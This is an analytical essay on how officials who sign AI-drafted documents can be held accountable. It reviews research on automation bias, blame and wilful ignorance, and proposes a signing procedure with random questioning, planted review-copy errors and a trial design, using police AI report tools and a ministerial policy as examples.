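The lawyers whom courts have sanctioned could have looked up their citations, but an official who signs a 60-page regulation may lack the time or training to check it, and holding her accountable doesn't provide either. She may also feel safer if she doesn't look, or if she agrees with the machine instead of overruling it. These are serious objections to accountability, but each applies to only some ways of arranging it.

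### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the system by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that supplied cooling water. But no instrument in the control room directly showed how much cooling water was in a crucial tank, and the reading they relied on misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

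Rules that require a person to oversee a machine can have the same effect, according to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). Green compared 41laws, bills and other policy documents on human oversight of algorithms with research on what people can do. Most of the research suggested that people cannot reliably do the job these policies give them. They rely on the algorithm too much, training only partly corrects this, and when they overrule the algorithm they tend to make the decision worse. Green concludes that the policies make faulty systems look safe and shift the blame to frontline staff.

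For example, police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, because they chose to use it. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm suits its task and that people can oversee it, then win public approval before using it.

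Green's argument applies better to some parts of an AI draft than to others. He is mostly concerned with predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge cannot look up the answer, and evaluating the algorithm's prediction may be harder than making one herself. Anyone can search for a reference in a draft, however. An estimate of what a regulation will cost is closer to the predictions Green discusses, and the signatory may have no good way to check it.

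It also matters who chose to use the AI. A minister who tells her staff to draft policies with a chatbot is in much the same position as the police chief. A junior official who has to approve whatever the chatbot produces is closer to the detective.

### What a signatory can reasonably answer for

Suppose an official signs twelve reports a week, each with 40 references. Looking them all up at five minutes each would take 40 hours, her whole working week. Threatening her with dismissal would not give her more time. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that time pressure and productivity targets can reduce human review to "procedural theater". The article is an opinion piece, but the arithmetic supports the same conclusion for this official.

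Her superiors could instead ask her to check ten randomly chosen references per report. This would take ten hours a week, which is still a lot but possible if they give her the time. They could also limit her duty to subjects she understands. She might be accountable for whether the sources exist and support the text, a lawyer for the legal definitions, and an economist for the cost estimate. If nobody in the office can check the cost estimate, the office should say so in the report, or she should refuse to sign it.

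The clearest difference between a signatory and the operators at Three Mile Island is that the signatory has the right to refuse, while the operators could not simply leave the reactor alone. But the right has to be real, because an official who would lose her job for delaying a report has little more control than the operators had. A signatory may also dismiss every difficult passage as somebody else's problem, so the office needs to divide up the work before anyone reads the draft.

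A signatory's lack of time or knowledge is therefore a strong objection to making her alone answer for every error in a document. She should still have to explain how she made the checks she had the time and knowledge to make, and a superior who gave her twelve reports a week to sign can still be held accountable.

### How outsiders judge control

Even if an office narrows the duty, people outside it may assume that the signatory controlled the whole text. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) compared how people who used an automated aid judged their own responsibility with how observers judged it. Sixty engineering students worked in pairs. One student judged whether simulated factory products were defective, with advice from an alert system, while the other watched from behind. Each pair used two systems, one about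 as accurate as the student working alone and one much more accurate.

The researchers defined a person's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about their choices that remains once one knows what the machine advised:

responsibility = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

Here X is the person's choice, Y is the machine's advice, and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. Someone who always follows the machine scores 0, and someone whose choices are unrelated to its advice scores 1. A reviewer who approves half of all drafts, and follows the machine's advice 90% of the time whether it favours approval or rejection, scores about 0.47.

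If the students had made the best possible use of the systems, they would have scored 0.12 with the accurate one and 0.69 with the weaker one. They scored 0.49 and 0.81 because they relied too much on their own judgement. Both users and observers recognised that the user contributed less with the accurate system, but observers saw a smaller difference. On a seven-point scale, users rated their own responsibility at 2.5 with the accurate system and 4.5 with the weaker one. Observers rated the users' responsibility at 3.1 and 4.2.

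So the observers took too little account of the machine's role, though the effect was modest. Their judgement of the accurate system was not clearly wrong, since users had interfered with it more than they should have. Douer and Meyer also describe an earlier study of a factory control room in which managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) provides a clearer case. Its 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself for a long time, then suddenly told the driver to take over. The driver failed to do so and crashed. On a 100-point scale, participants held the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more than the manufacturer. They realised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but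 they did not blame that driver any less. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to read the news.

*Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments with 2,668 people, who held occupants of driverless cars more responsible for an accident than passengers in an ordinary taxi, although neither could control the vehicle.

Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on signatories. But if outsiders judge them the same way, an official who was asked to check ten references may take the blame for an error in the eleventh. She would have a better defence if the document itself stated what she had checked.

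### Choosing not to know

Suppose an official looks up ten references and cannot find the last one. If she signs anyway and the reference proves to be fake, a critic can say that she had been warned. If she had never looked, she would not have had that warning. A rule that punishes only people who knew about an error therefore gives her a reason not to look for one.

People avoid inconvenient knowledge even when it is free. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants divide money between themselves and another person. In the basic version, they could take $6 and leave the other person $1, or they could each get $5. About three-quarters (14 of 19) chose the equal split.

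In another version, participants could see only their own payoffs. There was an even chance that the other person's payoffs were swapped, so that taking $6 would be better for both. Participants could click a button to find out, but 14 of 32 did not. Of the 16 participants who faced the original payoffs, only six chose the equal split.

These groups were very small, but later work supports the finding. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009), a comment with the same main title, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from similar experiments, covering 6,531 people. On average, 40% avoided information about how their choices would affect others, and this reduced altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points.

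If the whole reduction came from the people who avoided the information, about two in five of them (15.6 ÷ 40) would have acted altruistically had they known, and the rest would have been selfish anyway. So some officials who prefer not to look at a reference list might still do the right thing if a colleague showed them the failed searches.

Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. These experiments involved no legal penalty for knowing, so an official whose liability depends on her knowledge has an additional motive not to know. Checking would also take her hours, whereas many participants would not click a button to find out. But she gains no money at another person's expense by leaving references unopened, and she has a professional duty to read what she signs.

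*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that biased beliefs are much easier to maintain when all of one's peers share them. An official whose colleagues all assume that the references in a draft are fine has little reason to question them. Stern warnings may not help. Vu suggests that a strongly moral tone can threaten people's self-image and encourage them to stay ignorant, though this idea still needs testing.

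### How the law treats wilful blindness

Courts have long recognised that people may avoid learning a fact so that they can later deny knowing it. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can treat someone who does this deliberately as if they had known the fact. The US Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that the person must both believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

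In the case, a company copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents without telling him that it had copied the design. The lawyer found no problem. The Court held that the company had been wilfully blind, so it could not rely on its ignorance of the patent. A signatory does something similar if she asks a colleague to review a draft but does not tell him that a chatbot wrote it, because she fears what he might find.

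The doctrine applies only to people who suspected something. An official who has never heard of invented references is not wilfully blind, and the Court said recklessness and negligence are not enough. An official's suspicion may also be too vague. Suppose she knows that about one in twenty AI-generated references is fake. She has no strong reason to doubt any particular one, but if the errors are independent, a draft with 40 references has an 87% chance of containing at least one fake. A court might or might not count that as believing a fake was highly probable, and someone would first have to prove that she believed it.

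A duty to inquire, like a lawyer's under Rule 11, avoids most of this difficulty because nobody has to prove what the lawyer suspected. An official with a similar duty protects herself by checking the references, whereas an official accountable only for what she knew might protect herself by not checking them. An official with a duty to inquire could still do the bare minimum or, if she chooses which references to check, open only those she expects to be sound.

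### The machine as a shield

An official who is accountable for her decisions may follow the AI because overruling it would be harder to defend. Suppose she must choose between the AI's answer and her own, and exactly one is right. Being wrong causes her 5 points of discomfort either way. Her superiors' blame adds 10 more if she wrongly overrules the AI, but only 4 if she wrongly follows it.

With no blame, she would overrule the AI whenever she thought it more than 50% likely to be wrong. With blame, she needs to be more than 62.5% sure (15 ÷ 24). If her superiors double the blame for both mistakes, she needs to be about 66% sure (25 ÷ 38). The stricter accountability makes her defer to the AI more, even though she wants the right answer as much as before.

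Some procedures create this imbalance openly. Green reports that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect, has required staff to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval. He mentions this as a safeguard that researchers should evaluate. The requirement may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes overriding the algorithm more work than agreeing with it.

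The public may judge people in a similarly lopsided way. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to act as potential jurors. Each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. If the AI had recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect the doctor.

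So agreeing with the AI protected doctors when it recommended what other doctors would do. An official who keeps a conventional passage in an AI draft might get the same protection, and a fabricated reference usually looks conventional. But the participants were judging a treatment decision on which reasonable doctors could differ, and keeping a citation to an article that does not exist is much harder to defend.

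People also seem to blame a reviewer less when the AI did more of the work. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 adults to rate, from 1 to 7, how responsible the human reviewer and the AI were for a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating information.

| What the AI and the reviewer did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
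|---|---|---|
| The AI organised documents and the reviewer made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| The AI made a recommendation that the reviewer could inspect and reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| The AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer looked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The reviewer who did least got the least blame. This may be fair, because the descriptions also gave that reviewer less authority. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of authority from the effect of the AI's role. It would be much less fair if the reviewer had chosen to leave most of the analysis to the AI. Liu and Li did not test that case, or compare reviewers who accepted the AI's advice with those who rejected it.

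These results seem to conflict with the car experiments, in which people blamed a driver who had almost no chance to act. The difference may lie in what people think the human was supposed to do. The driver was supposed to take over when alerted, whereas the reviewer in the last scenario was supposed to look only for obvious errors. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, fits this explanation. Across its three studies with 628 people, blame depended on whether the human or the machine had broken a norm. The more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other, so an official may escape some blame by blaming the chatbot.

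The shield may reduce blame from an audience more than it reduces the signatory's own guilt. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had people decide how to divide money, jointly with either another person or a machine, and found no difference between the two groups in how responsible or guilty people felt. Sharing a decision with another person may already make people feel less responsible than deciding alone, so the result does not show that machines have no effect.

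Judges have mostly refused to accept the machine as an excuse. The excuse is more useful to an official whose audience questions her only when she departs from the AI's text. It is much less useful if her superior questions her as closely about the passages she kept as about those she changed. In the example above, if she were blamed equally for wrongly following the AI and for wrongly overruling it, she would again overrule it whenever she thought it more than 50% likely to be wrong, however heavy the blame was.

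## How could a signatory be made to engage with an AI draft?

Most penalties for signing a bad document apply only if someone finds an error in it. As AI drafts improve, errors become rarer and signatories have less reason to look for them. An organisation can avoid this by also asking signatories about the text, whether or not anyone has found a mistake.

### When checking pays

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how the reason to check disappears. Suppose an official would need six hours to check a report before signing it. If her superiors punish only discovered errors, checking is worth

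value of checking = h × d × q × L

where h is the chance that the draft contains a serious error, d is the chance that checking finds it, q is the chance that somebody exposes an error she missed, and L is the penalty, measured in the hours of work she would do to avoid it. Let d be 0.5, q be 0.2 and L be 1,000 hours. If one draft in ten contains a serious error, checking is worth 10 hours to her, so she does it. If only one in fifty does, checking is worth 2 hours, and she signs without reading.

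Her superiors could increase the penalty, but to make six hours of checking worthwhile, it would have to be 3,000 hours at an error rate of 2%, or 12,000 hours (about seven years of work) at 0.5%. Auditing every report after signature would help more. If auditors exposed every error she missed, checking would again be worth 10 hours at an error rate of 2%, but only 5 hours at 1%.

If she instead faces a 10% chance of being questioned about the report's content, and would lose the equivalent of 80 hours by being unable to answer, reading the draft is worth 8 hours to her, however good it is.

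This assumes that she knows the probabilities, cares only about the penalty, and will certainly pass if she has read the report and certainly fail if she hasn't. It also assumes that reading well enough to answer questions catches errors. That assumption is the weakest, because someone can learn what a document says without checking whether it is true.

The model leaves out professional pride, which makes many people check without any threat, and the harm that errors do to everyone else. If a serious error does 10,000 hours' worth of harm to the public, six hours of checking prevents 100 hours of harm on average at an error rate of 2%. Signing unread can therefore make sense for the official even though the expected harm to the public far outweighs the time saved.

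The model also treats d as fixed, although *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If d fell to 0.3 at an error rate of 2%, checking would be worth only 1.2 hours.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) study people who are paid to correct an AI's work. They prove that if pay depends only on whether the finished work is right, the amount needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. Random spot checks do not solve this, because most of the work they cover would be right even if nobody had read it.

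Yin and colleagues propose making the AI give wrong answers on a small share of tasks and paying people a bonus for catching them. The reward for checking then depends on how often the employer plants errors rather than on how often the AI makes them. Questioning a signatory about the content uses the same principle. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only in simulations.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment by Dell'Acqua, supports the more pessimistic half of the model. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and told them how good their AI assistant was. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time on the résumés and judged them less accurately than those with a worse one. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference, so seniority may offer little protection against this effect.

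Employers have other options, though none is very attractive for official documents. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which a rational employer might choose a less reliable AI to keep people alert. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) proposes a bonus for decisions that people make independently of the AI. If a ministry paid officials a bonus for departing from a draft, they would probably make some unnecessary changes.

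### Questioning by lot

After an official signs, someone outside her department could draw lots to decide whether she will be questioned. If she is, a second draw picks the examiner from a pool of perhaps twelve people. She knows who is in the pool but not whom she will face, so she cannot tailor her answers to one superior. In the 1989 experiment, people thought most self-critically when they did not know their audience's views. The pool must include people who disagree with each other. Otherwise she could predict her examiner's view whoever was drawn.

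The passages that the signatory is questioned on can also be chosen at random. Suppose she has to answer four out of five questions correctly. If she has read the report carefully and has a 90% chance of answering each question, she has a 92% chance of passing. If she has read only the summary and has a 30% chance of answering each one, her chance of passing is 3%. Reading the report carefully is then worth about seven hours of her time, slightly less than in the simple model but still more than the six hours it takes.

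The signatory should be questioned on the day her name is drawn. If she had a week to prepare, she could sign everything unread and study a report only when her name came up. At a 10% chance of questioning, she would then spend an average of 36 minutes per report instead of six hours.

She might also pass by studying an AI-written summary, so some questions should be about her checks, such as "Which source did you open for this figure, and what did you find there?" Malatsi could probably have answered questions about his policy's proposals, but not about how he had checked its sources.

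The evidence for this design is indirect and comes mainly from laboratory experiments on opinions and predictions. The *BMJ* reviewers did not write better reports when the public might read them, but nobody was going to question those reviewers about randomly chosen passages.

Police officers already face something similar, because a defence lawyer may question them about a report they signed. The police lawyer Eric Atstupenas told a conference of police chiefs that "the software does not testify", according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* But he also warned that officers who check their first few AI drafts closely may stop doing so after dozens of accurate ones. Officers cannot know which report will reach a courtroom, but they can expect hostile questions there, and that expectation may encourage them to prepare a defence.

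The main drawback is the time it takes the examiner. Preparing good questions about a long report takes perhaps a day, which is feasible for one report in ten but probably not for all of them.

### Reasons in the signatory's own words

An organisation can also ask the signatory to write a page explaining why she approves the document's main provisions. In *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (2024), Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union describes an argument by Andrew Ferguson, an expert on police technology, that having to write down why they stopped or searched someone reminds officers of the legal limits on their power, and that AI drafting removes this reminder. A minister who has to write her own reasons may similarly discover that she cannot explain a provision she was about to approve.

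The argument is plausible, but Stanley offers no measurements to support it. In the forecasting tournament, people who were held accountable for their process wrote explanations that were more useful to others, but their own forecasts were slightly less accurate.

AI can also write the reasons. Draft One, which drafts police reports from body-camera audio, shows how easily this could happen. Officers can dictate or type their own recollections before it produces a draft. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the program will "polish" these details and work them into its narrative. It does not store what the officer said or typed, so a supervisor cannot tell how much of the account came from the officer.

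Stanley suggests that officers record a spoken account, have a computer transcribe it and keep the audio. A minister could do the same, talking for five minutes without a screen about why she is approving a policy. She could still memorise a chatbot's script, but an examiner who asked about her reasons would have a fair chance of noticing.

Spoken or written expectations are also more useful if the minister records them before reading the draft, and half an hour of note-taking is a small burden. Stanley makes this point about officers who watch body-camera footage before giving a statement. The footage can alter their memories, so the statement and the footage are no longer independent evidence. Reading a draft may alter a minister's memory of what she wanted from a policy just as easily.

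Requiring a minimum amount of editing is a poor substitute for requiring reasons. Police departments can set Draft One to reject a report until the officer has changed at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. But moving words counts as changing them, so an officer could meet the requirement by swapping two paragraphs. An officer whose draft was already accurate would still have to change it.

### Planted errors

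An organisation can put deliberate mistakes into a draft to see whether the signatory finds them. Draft One has an optional setting that inserts sentences such as "The international spy network was revealed to be a group of highly trained squirrels", and the officer cannot submit the report until she has removed them.

The setting forces officers to look at the text, but it is a weak test of whether they check it, because anyone can spot the squirrels by skimming. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a Draft One report which claimed that someone had threatened a woman's life, although she said on the footage that there had been no threats. An officer caught the mistake while testing the program on an old case, but he could not have caught it by looking for something silly.

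Obvious errors have some use, because people do miss them. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) found that even professional journalists filmed AI-drafted scripts without correcting made-up phrases. But Draft One blocks the report when an error remains, so an officer can try to submit it unread and then look for the error. The audit entries described in Axon's guide do not include failed attempts, so the officer's supervisor may never learn of the attempt.

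The guide gives no evidence that the inserted errors make officers read more carefully. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying of the feature that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". EFF, a digital rights group, reports that on at least three occasions a bug let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread reports. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) reports that some departments have switched off a different safeguard, one that showed which reports AI had written. Inserted errors will probably not last either if the police they are meant to test can switch them off.

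California's SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, made some safeguards compulsory (Vince, 2025, *New Calif. Law Outlines New AI Police Reporting Guidelines*). A police report written with AI must state that AI was used and name the program. The officer must also sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts "are true and correct", according to the text in the ETO AGORA database. Departments must keep the first AI draft and an audit trail, but the provisions described here do not require planted errors.

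The law seems to have led Axon to change its Draft One software. Before the law passed, EFF found that Draft One did not save its first drafts, so no one could see what officers had corrected. Axon has since added an option to keep them, which it says supports new legislation, but the option is off by default. Keeping drafts doesn't make anyone check them, but a researcher could now compare the first draft, the footage and the signed report to measure how many errors officers catch.

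Not every court accepts an officer's signature as sufficient. In a case from Gilbert, Arizona, an officer had signed a statement that they had reviewed a Draft One report in detail. The court commissioner still gave the evidence limited weight because he could not tell how much of it the AI had written, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. This gives police a reason to keep better records even when nobody has found an error. But if courts discount every report that discloses AI use, officers outside California also have a reason not to disclose it.

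Errors planted in a minister's draft need to be hard enough to miss when skimming but easy enough to catch when reading carefully. If a careful reader catches each error 70% of the time, she will miss all three planted errors only 3% of the time, so missing all three is good evidence that she did not read the text. Missing just one is only weak evidence. If she would catch each error only 25% of the time, as the medical reviewers did, she would miss all three 42% of the time even if she read carefully.

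Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that an AI made and somebody later corrected, since these resemble the errors that matter. However, AI can also find many planted errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes researchers who planted errors in scientific papers and found that their first set was too easy for AI models to detect. A signatory could paste the draft into a chatbot and pass the check without reading it. This would catch some of the genuine errors, but it would not show that she had engaged with the text.

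The greatest risk is that a planted error ends up in the published document. An organisation can avoid this by planting errors only in a review copy and publishing from a separate master copy.

### How a minister could approve a 300-page policy

Suppose a minister has to approve a 300-page national water policy that her staff drafted with AI. Reading it at three minutes a page would take her 15 hours, and she lacks the expertise to check all of it. The approval procedure therefore has to divide the work before anyone starts reading.

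Before the review, the minister's staff disclose how they used AI and hand the draft to a keeper, who could be the clerk of a parliamentary committee. The minister reviews the 40 pages that contain the main decisions, and five officials review about 52 pages each, according to their expertise. Researchers look up all 200 references. The keeper plants three errors in each person's pages and marks every page "review copy: contains deliberate errors", without saying how many. For example, a water licence might last 15 years in the main text and 25 in an annex. The warning should help, since people selecting job applicants checked more after learning that their AI made mistakes.

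Everyone also learns at this stage that they may have to answer questions after signing. The minister then writes down what she expects the policy to do and what would make her refuse it. She doesn't show this note to the drafters.

During the review, she spends her time roughly as follows.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Writing her expectations before she opens the draft | 30 minutes |
| Reading the 40 pages of decisions | 2 hours |
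| Reading ten random pages from the rest | 30 minutes |
| Opening ten random sources | 50 minutes |
| Discussing doubts with the responsible officials | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Recording her reasons in her own words | 1 hour |
| **Total** | **6 hours** |

If she finds that licences last 15 years in one place and 25 in another, she reports the discrepancy to the keeper, who tells her whether it was planted. If it was a genuine mistake, the keeper has the drafters correct the master copy.

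When she signs, her statement lists the pages she read, the sources she opened, and the officials who checked the rest. The statement appears in the published policy so that readers do not assume she checked everything herself.

After she signs, but before publication, the keeper opens the list of planted errors. If she missed all three, she has to reread her pages and face questions. Otherwise the keeper tosses a coin to decide whether she is questioned. A one-in-ten chance of questioning would suit an official who signs a hundred reports a year, but a minister who signs two long policies a year would have a 43% chance of never being questioned in a four-year term. With a coin toss, a failure only has to be as bad for her as losing 16 hours to give her the same incentive to read, equivalent to 8 hours of her time.

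If she loses the coin toss, the keeper draws an examiner from a pool nominated half by the government and half by the opposition. The examiner questions her that afternoon about her 40 pages, her sources and her reasons. If she fails, the policy goes back for another review and the committee publishes the result. Most ministers would probably give up far more than 16 hours to avoid that. The five officials face the same rules, but with a one-in-ten chance of being questioned.

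The planted errors also help the keeper estimate how many genuine errors remain. Suppose the six reviewers find 12 of the 18 planted errors and 10 genuine ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the reviewers have caught about two-thirds of the genuine errors, so the draft had about 15 and about five remain. This is a rough estimate, but it would be a good reason to review the draft again.

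The procedure would take about 64 hours: 6 for the minister, 25 for the officials, 17 for the references, 8 for planting errors and an average of 8 for the examiners. That would use up some of the time the AI saved. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, gave up Draft One after a three-month trial, partly because reviewing its drafts took so long. If a ministry cannot spare 64 hours for a national policy, it should probably publish a shorter policy.

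Somebody must also have the power to impose the procedure. A minister can make her officials answer questions, but only Parliament or the head of government is likely to make her answer them. If her party controls the committee, the committee may be reluctant to publish a failure.

### A trial of the procedure

A trial would need to separate the effect of questioning from the effect of writing things down. Researchers could recruit 400 officials who approve documents as part of their jobs and randomly assign 100 to each of four groups.

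| Group | Before reading | When signing | After signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | No additional task | General statement of approval | No questioning |
| Writing | Notes on expectations | Specific statement and reasons | No questioning |
| Questioning | Warning about the lottery | General statement of approval | One-in-ten chance of questioning |
| Both | Notes and warning | Specific statement and reasons | One-in-ten chance of questioning |

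Each official would review four fictional 40-page policies drafted by AI, one every two weeks, with four hours for each. Any writing would have to be done within the four hours, so that every group had the same amount of time. In every group, auditors would check a few random pages, and anyone who had signed off on an error in those pages would have to attend a half-day course. Anyone who failed to answer an examiner's questions would face the same penalty.

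The researchers should also vary the quality of the early drafts. Half of each group would get three drafts with ten errors each, and the other half would get three with one error each. Everyone would learn these numbers afterwards, because they might not otherwise notice the drafts' quality. The fourth draft would be the same for everyone. If the model is right, officials who are used to good drafts will find fewer errors in it than the others, unless they expect questions.

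The fourth draft would contain 12 planted errors. Four would be invented references, and four would be real sources that do not support the text. The other four would be deletions, such as a missing explanation of how the drafters calculated a cost. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* reports that its researchers had to delete text to make their errors difficult enough. A pilot study should confirm that careful readers find some of the 12 errors but rarely all. Officials could use AI tools as they normally would, provided that the researchers recorded that use.

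The main measure would be how many of the 12 errors were still in the draft when the official signed it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI companies, the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. Scorers who do not know which group each official was in should also count the correct passages that officials rejected. Otherwise, an official who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

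If officials' scores typically varied by about two errors, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 0.6 errors from questioning. The effect of questioning would have to differ by at least 1.1 errors between officials with good early drafts and those with bad ones for the trial to detect the difference reliably. Detecting smaller effects would require a larger trial.

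If officials who expect questions can explain the draft better but leave just as many errors in it, the lottery has prepared them for an interview without improving their checking. If they find more invented references but no more missing explanations, it has made them more diligent but not more expert. A government could then keep the lottery for references and ask specialists to look for what is missing.
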